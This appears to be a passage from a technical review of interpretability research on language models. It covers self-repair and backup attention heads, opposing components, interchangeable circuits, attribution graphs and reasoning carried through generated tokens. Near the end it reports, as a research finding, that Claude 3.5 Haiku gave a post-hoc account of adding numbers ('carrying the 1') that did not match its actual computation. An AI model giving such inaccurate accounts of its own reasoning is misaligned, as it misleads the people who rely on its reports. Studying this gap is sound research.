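Here $\delta_u$ is the vector of logit changes when head $u$ is removed from the intact model, $\delta_{u|S}$ is the same vector when $S$ has already been removed, and $p$ contains the intact model's probabilities. A shift shared by all logits does not affect the variance. Suppose removing a head has no effect in the intact model but, once $S$ is removed, lowers one token's logit by 2, and that token has probability 0.5. The variance rises from 0 to 4·0.5·0.5 = 1, so the head scores 1. A head with the same effect in both states scores 0, however important it is.

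They tested the method on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as $S$. Of the other 141 heads, Wang and colleagues had listed eight as backups. The table gives the chance that a random backup ranks above a random other head, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Heads ranked by | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate on the intact model | 0.665 |
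| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect | 0.941 |

A control experiment removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, which did similar damage. The score fell to 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing. With normalisation frozen, the score rose to 0.983 and the backups kept about 80% of their growth, so normalisation doesn't explain why they stand out.

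The comparison favours methods of this kind because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. A measure close to their criterion scored 0.971. More surprisingly, a ranking based on which heads tend to be active together scored 0.93.

A freezing test is better evidence that these heads compensate for the removed name movers. Removing the name movers lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues also froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model, the lead fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads the method itself ranked highest lowered the lead by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the result for random heads varied widely.

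The method is less convincing outside this circuit. In twelve tests covering four kinds of primary head, the ranking agreed with the measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an induction circuit improved it more than adding random heads did. Adding the next-strongest induction heads worked at least as well in three of those models.

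### Opposition in the intact model

Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing needs to switch on when a component is removed. They studied how four instruction-tuned models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these core neurons on the dose scale from the previous section, where 1 is normal and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. For each later component $r$, they then measured its contribution to the verdict at every dose $\lambda$:

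$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The first term doesn't depend on the core neurons' signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ gives the strength and sign of the component's response to that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

Suppose a counterweight has an own term of 0.2 and a slope of −0.6. It contributes −0.4 in the intact model, 0.2 at dose 0 and 0.8 at dose −1. Its response to the signal follows the same rule throughout, but someone who compares the intact model with only one altered run would see an opposing component turn into a supporting one, as if it had become a backup.

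Of the 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at two intermediate doses, depending on the model. Slopes were steeper where the core neurons' write directions more closely matched what the later component reads, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. Much of this apparent repair therefore looks like ordinary communication with a negative sign.

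The ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for components in general, because the candidates were components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. The results at intermediate doses also don't rule out other smooth curves. Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the indirect-object circuit, where seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

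### Neighbouring layers that cancel each other

Whole layers can also oppose each other in normal runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers write, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers wrote partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2, but layers further apart did not. The opposition came mostly from MLPs, was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, and developed during pretraining.

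To test whether one layer responds to the other, they scaled the first layer's write in the next layer's input. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and the response was close to linear. When they removed it, the cosine often became positive, meaning the next layer partly wrote what was missing. They caution that removing a layer's write puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, and this compensation may have a different cause.

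The opposition is selective: along the strongest directions of a layer's write, the next layer's response tended either to cancel the write completely or to strengthen it by about half. In a made-up example, a layer writes (4, 2) and the next layer responds with (−4, 1), leaving (0, 3). For a token with direction (1, 0), direct logit attribution assigns 4 to the first layer and −4 to the second. If the second write is purely a response to the first, removing the first layer's write doesn't change that logit.

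This can't explain self-repair in general, because the pattern is absent in GPT-2, the model family in which researchers first described backup name movers and copy suppression.

### Released suppression and backup in six models

Gupta and colleagues compared six sizes of Pythia on 2,000 indirect-object sentences. In each model, they removed retrieval heads, which attend to the earlier names and include the equivalents of name movers. They chose how many to remove so that the lost contribution was about 0.8 logits.

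| Model | Contribution removed | Released suppression | Other heads | MLPs | Normalisation | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | +0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | +0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | +0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | −0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | −0.561 |
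| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | −0.581 |

The three smallest models fully made up for the loss. Most of the recovery came from released suppression in the 410M model, and nearly all of it came from other heads in the next two. The three largest models recovered only about a third to a half of the loss.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models rely more on suppression because their middle layers favor the right name too strongly. In the four smaller models, the right name's lead over the other name is higher in the middle layers than at the output, so later suppression may correct this overshoot. In the two largest models, the lead peaks at the output. The evidence is only correlational, and the overshoot disappears when the researchers compare the right name with the rest of the vocabulary instead of the other name.

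A model can have backups even when the net response is small, because some heads may react in the opposite direction and cancel much of the backups' help. In the 12B model, the other heads' responses added up to only 0.071, but when Gupta and colleagues held the 34 heads with the most helpful responses at their intact outputs, the right name's lead fell by a further 0.297. For the 2.8B model, the two figures were 0.093 and 0.840.

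The trend is based on one trained model per size and on sentences from 30 templates. The researchers counted exactly two heads as suppressors in every model. If other heads suppress the answer too, any weakening of their suppression appears in the table as backup. The numbers are therefore better evidence of how much repair occurred than of how much came from backups.

### Where the explanations conflict

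Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant components that a failure activates, while Ahmad and colleagues describe a response already present in the intact model. Much of this disagreement is about words. A counterweight opposes the removed signal but can still support the right answer. For example, a head with an own term of 1.1 and a slope of −0.5 contributes 0.6 to the right answer in the intact model and 1.6 at dose −1. The eight documented backups behave much like this as a group. They were not dormant in the intact model, where they already contributed 0.57, and their contribution rose to 1.68.

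Both accounts also fit the finding that the backups contributed more as Gong and colleagues removed more name movers. A truly dormant component would do nothing until the signal fell below some level, so its response would have a kink there. Ahmad and colleagues found no kink in the components that follow their rule, but three of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small don't follow it, and some of those three might still be dormant in this sense.

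Studies also disagree about whether backup heads respond to the removed heads directly. If they do, hiding the removed heads' output from a backup alone should produce the same response as a full removal. Gupta and colleagues did this in the Pythia models by cutting the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads. Copy-suppression heads suppressed the answer less, as they do after a full removal, but backup heads barely changed or contributed slightly less. So the suppressors seem to read the retrieval heads directly, while the backups react to other changes that follow the removal. Ahmad and colleagues' match between write and read directions covers only direct links, so it can't explain an indirect response.

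Normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the repair that Ahmad and colleagues checked, compared with 14% in Gupta and colleagues' 410M model and 18% in the 12B model. These figures are compatible, because setting heads to zero tends to shrink the residual stream, while giving a neuron its value for the opposite answer does not necessarily do so.

None of these accounts explains why training produces opposing heads. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on indirect-object sentences. The opposing heads became stronger, though training on this task should have weakened them if they only got in the way. After three passes through the data, the backup head L10H10 also behaved like a name mover, and its contribution had grown from 0.4 to 1.8. A little more training can therefore change whether a head counts as a backup.

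### Different circuits with the same function

As the previous section explained, a search for a circuit may keep only one of several interchangeable links. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the resulting differences between circuits are meaningful.

They used a copying task in which the model is given "A B C D", then later "A B C", and must predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands in the training data, with a mixed set as a control. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found 75 circuits.

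The circuits for different bands contained different links, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences may not mean that the models process rare and common tokens differently, because links found for only one band also helped on the others. In all models above 70 million parameters, the links shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Internal activations were interchangeable between bands, and repeated searches within one band gave different circuits too. Makou and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller study of subject-verb agreement.

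They also checked that their tests can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised pair after another. In six of these models, removing components directly showed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the tests found differences in both structure and function. The negative result on the copying task is therefore fairly convincing, although the transfer test could miss accuracy differences of about one or two percentage points. The study didn't test whether the circuits use the same token positions, so it can't show that they pass information between the same tokens.

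A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on how it is tested. Some tests keep every outgoing link of each selected component, while stricter ones keep only the links that the search selected. The looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit that passes it may contain useful components, but passing is weak evidence that the listed links between them are enough.

Oskin found similar variety among the small sets of components that reproduce a single prediction. He ran his search from two starting points, one of them random. On average, 31% of the components that appeared in either resulting set appeared in both. About a fifth of the pairs had no components in common, so two separate sets can each produce the same token.

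### Parallel, redundant or mediated

A small loss after removing A can come from several structures, and freezing helps to separate them. Consider three invented cases in which A is one component and B another:

- **Backup.** A adds 4 to the answer's lead. B adds nothing while A works and 4 when A is gone.
- **Suppression.** A adds 4, and B subtracts 3 in response to A.
- **Shared receiver.** A and B both feed a later neuron, which adds 4 if it receives either input.

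| Case | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without A, with B frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Suppression | 1 | −3 | 4 |
| Shared receiver | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Freezing B increases the loss in the first two cases because B normally changes its output when A is removed. In the third case, no information passes between A and B, and they are redundant only because of how the later neuron uses their outputs.

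Head A and its backup both write directly to the logits, but what the backup writes also depends on A, possibly through other components. Copy suppression involves a similar dependence. A suppressing head at "to" makes a negative parallel contribution to the logit of "Mary", but it also reads the name movers' output at the same position. The effect of removing both it and a name mover therefore may not equal the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

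Whether a component is redundant depends on the output in question and on the rest of the model. Two heads may be interchangeable when the model chooses between "Mary" and "John" but not for other predictions, and removing a third head can make both necessary.

The term "mediated effect" should include negative effects. If component A adds 4 to the output and causes component B to subtract 4, A's total effect is zero even though its direct effect and its effect through B are both large. Someone who measures only the total effect would wrongly conclude that A does nothing.

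If a link between two components is missing from one extracted circuit, that is weak evidence that they don't communicate, because the search may have kept an interchangeable link instead. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the links that appear in most runs. This gives a more stable circuit, but it can drop real links if each run keeps a different interchangeable one, so researchers still need to test the link directly.

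## Predictions that use both structures

In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect-object identification, attention heads pass information between tokens in several steps before the name mover heads add to the same logit in parallel. A model with a single attention layer can't work this way, because none of its heads can take another head's output as input. Tiny models trained only on indirect-object identification therefore show how well a model can do the task with parallel contributions alone, and what changes when a second layer lets heads communicate.

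### The same task with one layer and with two

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, each text consists of a start marker, two different names, one of these names again, and a separator. The model must answer with the name that appears only once, such as "John" after "John Mary Mary". With six names, there are 60 such sequences. The models have streams of eight numbers and no MLPs or normalisation.

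A model without attention gives all six names the same probability. With one head, it gives about half of the probability to each name in the sequence, so it finds the two candidates but can't choose between them. With two heads in one layer, it always answers correctly. (Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so the perfect score is no evidence about new ones.)

The attention formula shows why one head isn't enough. The separator's query is the same in every sequence, because no earlier layer has written at that position. The ratio between its attention to the first name and its attention to the second therefore can't depend on the third. Suppose the head treats all names alike and raises the logits of those it attends to. It must attend more to the first name than to the second to answer "John Mary Mary" correctly, and more to the second than to the first to answer "John Mary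 John". It can't do both, because the two sequences start with the same two names. If the head instead lowers the logits of the names it attends to, the four names absent from the sequence get higher logits than John and Mary.

Two heads can together favor the right name. The first separates the two candidate names from the absent names by writing mainly along the sum of the candidates' directions. The second separates the candidates from each other by writing mainly along the difference, the right name's direction minus the wrong one's. For example, if the first head adds 3 to both candidates' scores, and the second adds 2 to the right name's score and subtracts 2 from the wrong one's, the right name has 5, the wrong one 1 and the absent names 0. The real division is less clean, because the second head's output also has a component along the sum.

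The paper also says that the second head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two isn't repeated. This can't be true for a fixed pair of first two names, because changing the third name doesn't change the ratio of the head's attention to them, though attention maps averaged over many pairs could show this pattern. A simpler explanation is that the first head adds both candidates and the second subtracts the third name. When all names were given the same average embedding, the second head attended mostly to the third name's position, which fits this explanation.

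The deeper model has two layers with one head each. At the third name, the first head's query depends on which name is there, so the head can compare that name with the earlier ones. The second head then attends from the separator mainly to this position. Subtracting the first layer's output from just one input of the second head lowered accuracy by about 100% for the queries, 93% for the values and 27% for the keys.

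The deeper model therefore relies on same-position communication through queries at the separator. It probably also relies on token-mediated communication through values, since the second head reads mostly from the third name. The test doesn't confirm that these positions are the ones involved, because it removed the first layer's output at every position at once. The paper's abstract attributes the composition mainly to "query-key interactions", but its figures show that the values matter much more than the keys.

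The paper suggests that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complex than the task requires. But the tiny model can rely on the repeated name always being third, while GPT-2 small has to find it anywhere in a sentence.

### Attribution graphs

Production models have too many components to inspect this way, and many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced single predictions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They used 30 million features from a transcoder, the kind of MLP approximation described under "Comparing token association scores". An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the output:

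1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention weights and active features.
2. Replace the MLPs with the features. Add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the model's activity, and keep the attention weights fixed.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. Remove the weak features and links, and group features with related meanings by hand.

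Fixing the attention weights makes the third step simple. If feature $s$ has activity $\alpha_s$, its contribution to the input of feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = \alpha_s\,w_{st}$$

where $w_{st}$ adds up all routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test the graph by changing features in the original model. They report that graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits, so a graph also may not be the only valid one.

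### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that it identifies the state and then the state's capital, and that it also uses a memorised direct association between Dallas and Austin.

In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote "Austin" as the output. Features for the word "capital" separately activate a group of features that promotes capitals in general. Both effects promote "Austin", much as two effects promoted "Italy" in the Colosseum example. The shortcut leads to "Austin" without passing through the "Texas" features.

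When the researchers inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, the features promoting capitals hardly changed, and the model named other states' capitals. When they inhibited the features promoting capitals, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. These results support the idea that the model uses two branches that start from different words and meet near the output.

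A replacement test supports the intermediate "Texas" step. When the researchers inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so any shortcut from Dallas still favoured "Austin", but the effect of the swapped features outweighed it.

This experiment doesn't measure how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. To measure the shortcut's contribution, one could hold the "Texas" features at their normal values, replace the "Dallas" features with those for another city, and record how much the lead of "Austin" falls. That drop would be the direct effect defined in the section on interventions, with "Texas" as the mediator.

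### The same steps in single neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used gradients to calculate each neuron's contribution, treating attention weights and normalisation as fixed. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons each contributed at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. They picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

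These are the same groups as in the feature graph of a different model. The researchers knew the earlier groups and chose the 23 neurons by hand, so this match is weaker evidence than their steering experiments. In those experiments, they multiplied the activity of each group by a number between −4 and 4, and every group except "state" could change the model's top prediction. Suppressing the "Texas" group, which has only two neurons, made the model name other states' capitals.

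They also steered a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 on 50 questions of this kind. Varying its activity between zero and twice its normal value was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most questions, so the state's name must already be a strong candidate. Representing the state as an intermediate result seems to make its name a more likely output as well as helping the model find the capital, so the model needs something that favours capitals over states.

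Arora and colleagues compared two ways of scoring links between neurons on a test of subject-verb agreement. One score included a neuron's effects on a later neuron through the MLPs between them, and the other counted only the direct effect. Circuits built from direct effects reproduced the model's behaviour better, reaching over 80% with about 100,000 links.

### Adding 36 and 59

For "36+59=", Lindsey and colleagues found two routes that calculate different properties of the answer. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and concludes that the sum is near 92. The other recognises that the numbers end in 6 and 9 and concludes that the sum ends in 5. Neither identifies 95 alone. With invented contributions to three candidate answers, the combination works like this:

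| | 85 | 92 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate route | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Last-digit route | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The odds of 95 against either of the others are about 20 to 1. Attention must first move information about both numbers to the equals sign. The routes then run in parallel, though each is itself a chain of features.

The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995. Suppressing the feature had little direct effect on the output but altered later features enough to change the predicted year. Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9 made the model predict 1998.

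A feature can also both communicate and contribute directly, and the two can have opposite effects on the answer. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 raise the logit of "9", the wrong answer, but also provide input to the later features that produce "27". Other features detect that the calculation has another step and favour the route to "27".

### Explaining where the heads looked

Attribution graphs take the attention weights as given. They can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why a head attended to the source token, and they add up the contributions of all the heads that moved the information. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) called this the main remaining problem in understanding attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain why heads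 attend where they do and to show each head's contribution separately.

They first describe the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. Let $f_a$ be the direction of a feature at the head's own position, with activity $\alpha_a$, and $f_b$ the direction of one at the position it might read, with activity $\beta_b$. Leaving out biases and errors, the head's match score is

$$s = \sum_a\sum_b \alpha_a\,\beta_b\; f_a^\top W_{QK} f_b$$

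Each term corresponds to one pair of features, so the list of terms shows which pairs increased the head's attention and which reduced it. This extends the distinction between query and key composition from heads to features.

The second calculation finds which head carried a link. If feature $s$ at position $j$ contributes to feature $t$ at position $i$ one layer later, the part that head $h$ carried is

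$$L_h = \alpha_s\,\alpha_t\,(f_t^\top W^h_{OV} f_s)\,a^h_{ij}$$

The number of possible paths through several attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore describe the residual stream with features at every layer, so that each link passes through at most one head. But the steps through MLPs are then no longer linear, so the strength of a link may apply only to the prompt studied.

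One example shows why it matters which heads carry a signal. Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked whether it is correct that a banana is yellow or, in another version, red. In both versions, features at "banana" send a strong signal to the position of the colour, and the source features don't clearly explain why the answers differ. They differ because different heads carry the signal. Concordance heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and their output marks the property as plausible. Discordance heads attend to it when the colour doesn't fit, and their output marks the statement as wrong.

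Suppose the pair "yellow" and "banana" adds 3 to a concordance head's match score and subtracts 3 from a discordance head's, and the only other position has a score of 0. The concordance head gives "banana" a weight of 0.95, and the discordance head gives it 0.05. If "red" replaces "yellow", the weights are reversed.

Kamath and colleagues tested this by replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one only in these heads' queries. The heads' attention changed as predicted, and the answer switched from yes to no. Switching an answer from no to yes took stronger interventions on the concordance heads than switching from yes to no took on the discordance heads. They suggest one possible explanation, which is that several heads may have to confirm different properties before the model accepts a statement, while a single mismatch may be enough for the model to reject it. Accepting would then work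 like an AND gate and rejecting like an OR gate.

The researchers also traced an induction example, in which the model completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally". At the first "Sally", heads attend to the title before the name and mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", later heads attend to names in general and to aunts' or uncles' names in particular. When the researchers removed the mark only from the later heads' keys, the model predicted other common aunts' names. The heads' values were unchanged, so this result supports key composition specifically.

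Between 3% and 10% of the model's heads had to change for this to work. When the attention of all other heads was frozen, fewer than half as many had to change. When some heads stop attending to "Sally", others apparently start, which is self-repair through attention.

A token's match score doesn't fully explain how strongly a head attends to it, because that also depends on the other tokens' scores, and researchers still have to search for these competing influences by hand. Many models also encode position by rotating queries and keys, which affects the scores but doesn't appear in the residual stream.

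Single heads may also be too small a unit of analysis. Jermyn and colleagues trained features to reproduce an attention layer's output in an 18-layer model. When each feature could use only one head, it took two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Describing the values of two layers with shared features took about half as many features as describing each layer separately. These results, which the researchers call preliminary, suggest that one exchange between tokens often uses several heads, sometimes in different layers.

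### Generated text as a channel

When a model generates text, each token it outputs becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Earlier positions can therefore influence later ones in two ways. The output token enters the new position as an embedding, and attention heads there can read the keys and values the model stored at every earlier position.

The chosen token can carry much less to later positions than the stored keys and values, but every layer can use it. In GPT-2 small, a choice among 50,257 tokens carries at most 15.6 bits, while the stored keys and values for one token contain 18,432 numbers (768 for the key and 768 for the value in each of 12 layers). The keys and values follow the ordering rule from the first section, so what a component computes in layer 10 is available at later positions only from layer 11. What the last MLP computes can reach later positions only by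 affecting which token the model chooses. That token enters at the first layer, so by writing down an intermediate result, the model can continue a calculation that needs more layers than it has.

*State over Tokens* (2025) describes the tokens a reasoning model generates as carrying the state of a computation, whether or not their English meaning explains the answer. Strictly, the stored keys and values add no information to the text, because the model could recompute them from it. But they hold intermediate results that a later position may not have enough layers to compute again.

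Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example in rhyming poems of a model storing information at one token position and using it at later ones. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers replaced them with features for another word, the final word's probability changed only if they made the replacement at the line break. The line break token stayed the same, so the effect had to reach the final word through what the model stored at that position.

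The planned word also influenced the words in between, such as "like", and these became input for the rest of the line. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" and let the model write a new line, which ended with the corresponding word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may plan only some of the time, or the features may not capture all of its planning.

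### Several routes during step-by-step reasoning

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh et al., 2024) studied this in Llama-2 7B, using invented categories so that the model couldn't rely on memorised facts. In a typical problem, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model has to work out whether Max is bright. The prompt also contains solved examples.

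Suppose the model has written "Max is a lempus. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is". The next answer, "tumpus", appears both in the question and in the text the model has just generated. To find out where the model gets it, Dutta and colleagues proceeded in three steps:

1. They replaced the outputs of 475 to 663 of the model's 1,024 heads with averages, depending on the reasoning step. The model still gave about 90% of its correct answers.
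2. They applied the unembedding to the remaining heads' outputs at the last position to find those that wrote the answer.
3. They traced back which positions these heads attended to and which earlier heads had written there.

At every step, several heads wrote the answer, all of them in the second half of the model. Some got it from the question and others from the generated text. The answer came from the question when the model only had to copy a statement, and also from the generated text when it had to combine two statements.

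Other heads supported the correct token by taking it from the solved examples, even though the word had a different role there. These heads became less common as the reasoning progressed. Parallel routes can also support different answers. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found this in prompts where factual recall and copying from the text lead to different answers.

Dutta and colleagues' evidence suggests several routes but is incomplete. A head that attends to "tumpus" doesn't necessarily copy it, and the researchers didn't disable each route separately to measure its contribution. Averaging out about half of the heads may also have changed how the others worked. The study covers only one rigid form of reasoning and leaves out the MLPs.

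*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, similarly concludes that chain-of-thought is a mixture of sequential steps, parallel shortcuts and occasional explanations made up afterwards. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave such an explanation when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the 1, but they did not find that method in its graph.

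Newer experiments intervene on the stored information. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers copied the hidden state at one token of a written solution into a run in which the same model answered directly. The second run could then reach the right answer even when the written solution was wrong. Useful states were more common in correct solutions and in middle to late layers. They also occurred more often at words such as verbs and names than at mathematical tokens, so the stored state can hold much more than the written word conveys. The experiment shows that the information was available, but not that the original run used it.

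*SCIT* (2026) removes the written token from the comparison by studying models that carry their intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of words. In models the size of GPT-2, the researchers replaced the stored values in middle to late layers with those from a matched problem, and the model gave the other problem's answer. Replacing the keys, or only the current hidden vector, had little effect. Damaging the same stored values also made the model lose its original answer more often than damage elsewhere did.

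Values from the exact matched problem worked better than values from a problem that shared only its answer or some of its intermediate quantities. So the stored values don't seem to hold the answer or a single intermediate result in a form that transfers freely between problems.

These results may not extend to larger models. In tests at the 8-billion-parameter scale, the layers that carried the answer could shift, or the transfer could fail on problems unlike those used in training. Attribution graphs can examine larger models in more detail, but according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), they take a lot of work and cover only individual examples.
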